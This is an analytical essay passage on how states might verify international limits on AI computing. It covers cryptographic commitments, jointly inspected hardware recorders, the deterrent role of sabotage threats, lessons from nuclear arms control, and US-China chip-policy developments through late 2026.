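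The tools now under development make the problem worse because they are meant first to enforce American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents this as an advantage, since governments could test the tools now and use them for a broader agreement later. But a Chinese official may not believe that a device the United States designed to keep chips out of China now serves a different purpose. Finding one hidden transmitter would make every later device suspect. At Karaj, the dispute over the IAEA's cameras did lasting damage to the monitoring record, even though Iran never published evidence of tampering.

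The history of arms control is evidence against the strongest form of this view. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Spying also helps inspectors. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites, so an agreement that ended all spying might be harder to verify.

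Unlike observation, sabotage damages what inspectors came to check. States could agree not to attack any cluster that another state had declared and opened to inspection. A state might doubt the promise, but it would still gain something by letting inspectors in.

### Whether the threat of sabotage can restrain a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea of deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Their argument is most attractive where monitoring fails, because a threat doesn't need the target's consent. A government that expects an attack on any project that looks threatening may choose a smaller project, or even invite inspectors in to show that it has nothing worth attacking.

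A threat to attack a cluster can deter cheating only if the threatening state can tell whether the owner is respecting the limit. As an invented example, suppose the state can see little of a closed cluster, and attacks with a 30 per cent chance if the owner respects the limit and a 40 per cent chance if the owner breaks it. Respecting the limit then reduces the owner's risk of attack by only 10 percentage points. If inspectors could reduce the chance of a mistaken attack to 5 per cent and raise the chance of a justified one to 70 per cent, the difference would be 65 points. Deterrence and monitoring can therefore support each other.

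Monitoring agreements can conflict with preparations for sabotage. A state that wants to be able to sabotage an air-gapped cluster at short notice probably has to plant its malware or recruit its agents in advance. The owner will look for them, and if it finds any, it will trust the next inspector less. A threat of open attack doesn't require hidden access, but it could start a war.

### Devices that both sides can examine

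A third view is that a well-protected state can accept monitoring if it can examine the equipment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind Harack and colleagues' report, describes the ideal scheme as one that proves a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. The report sets out a way to come close to this:

1. As the host's cluster works, a recorder produces short strings called cryptographic commitments. Each one is tied to a particular piece of data without revealing it, so the host can't substitute different data later.
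2. The host later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre checks that the data match the commitments, then tests whether the computing followed the rules. The inspecting state can contribute tests that the host doesn't see.
4. Both states receive the results but not the data.

Commitments suit a cluster that restricts outgoing traffic because they are small. A common kind is 32 bytes long, so even a one-megabit-per-second link could send it in about a quarter of a millisecond. The data behind the commitments are much larger, so the host might have to carry the data to the neutral centre on encrypted drives.

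Some AI chips can already produce such commitments through a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. The other option is to put a separate recorder in the network equipment. This would suit China better because it would work with Chinese AI chips. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install these recorders within months. They could use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could test or manufacture together.

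Open designs would let each side's engineers look for hidden functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. It says the devices would have to be fully open source and able to resist tampering even by a state. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which neither side has to trust the AI chip's internals. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so both sides would also have to examine finished devices.

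A host would also worry about versions of the design that enforce rules on future use, because the enclosure could permanently disable the AI chip if it detected tampering. The host would see this as a kill switch, the kind of feature China's regulator asked Nvidia about in 2025. An attacker who learned how to trigger it could permanently disable the cluster's chips without entering the building. A device that only keeps records doesn't need this power, so a host would find it easier to accept, though the device could reveal a violation only after it happened.

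Choosing at random which devices to take apart and which to install would help to show that the factory had built them as designed. Suppose the two sides make 200 recorders, take 100 apart and install 20 of the rest. If a saboteur has altered one recorder, it has a 50 per cent chance of being taken apart and only a 10 per cent chance of being installed. If the saboteur has altered ten, the chance that none of them is taken apart is less than one in 1,000. Taking an altered recorder apart exposes the sabotage only if the engineers recognise the alteration.

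Neither side should be able to control which recorder is selected. Each could write down a number from 1 to 200 and give the other a commitment to it before either side reveals its number. If the numbers are 137 and 94, they add up to 231, and subtracting 200 gives 31, so they select recorder 31. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't control the result.

Taking half a batch apart is affordable for small recorders but not for AI chips. An owner who wanted 10,000 working chips would have to buy 20,000 and destroy half, which would waste $110 million at $11,000 a chip.

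A test rigged to steal information can leak less if it can return only yes or no. Testing whether a training run exceeded the agreed cap reveals very little about the run, but a series of yes-or-no questions can reveal much more. Ten well-chosen questions could place the size of the run in one of 1,024 ranges, so the agreement has to specify the questions and limit their number.

A yes-or-no result also doesn't show why a check failed. If one check in 1,000 fails because of a faulty recorder, 10,000 checks will produce about ten false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate them, and each investigation might reveal more than the original check. Harack and colleagues leave negotiators to decide whether people should step in when the automatic result is unclear.

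### Problems without a solution yet

Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They don't know how difficult, expensive or slow it would be to install network recorders widely. They also call for research on whether confidential computing can resist the most sophisticated attacks, and on how to build a neutral centre that keeps data safe from every state, including those running it.

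The AI chips would also be difficult to verify, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues describe making such a chip jointly as an open problem. A third state that joined the agreement later would have the same difficulty checking every chip already installed.

The enclosures aren't ready either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that early versions may have to compromise on security, which is a serious weakness in a device that has to withstand attacks by a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) also concludes that researchers need to make significant progress on several problems before states can be confident that others are complying.

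A technically sound method may still be politically unacceptable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys and rates ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, but it sets aside objections based on sovereignty. Its ratings therefore can't show whether a government that fears sabotage would agree to any of these methods.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Baker's 2023 study gives some grounds for optimism. It covers three groups of nuclear agreements, on the spread of weapons, the size of arsenals and weapons tests. In each group, the strongest widely used monitoring system has had no known major failure, although a violation that nobody has discovered would not appear in the record.

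The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite these inspections, and governments then strengthened the system. Baker points out that all the strongest monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker suggests starting with limited monitoring of AI that states can expand when they have the political will.

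Baker's optimism depends on preparation, especially on secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check, whereas nobody has an equivalent way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is stronger against an agreement on how AI systems behave than against a cap on chips or electricity, because inspectors can count chips and read meters.

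### Where governments stood in December 2026

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to fight smuggling. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), a House committee approved it 42 to 0, in a form that doesn't require companies to install location trackers or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the bill's supporters, says it requires location verification. Both could be right if companies may verify a chip's location without building a tracker into it.

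The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nvidia had already announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

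The government moved faster on rented computing. Its rule of 16 November requires permission to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centres also have to find out who owns their customers. Washington could learn more from this about Chinese companies' use of foreign clusters, but nothing about clusters inside China. The rule also gives those companies another reason to build there.

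China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing had also denounced the plan in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. Both reactions were to wider trade restrictions, so they don't show whether China would reject a location check that applied equally to both countries.

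In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the agreement, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

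Even the planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. Either could take part without letting foreigners into its clusters, but the other would have little way of knowing which incidents it had left out.

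President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. No public agreement lets either country inspect the other's clusters to check compliance with limits on AI.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This promise would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious work, states would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons.
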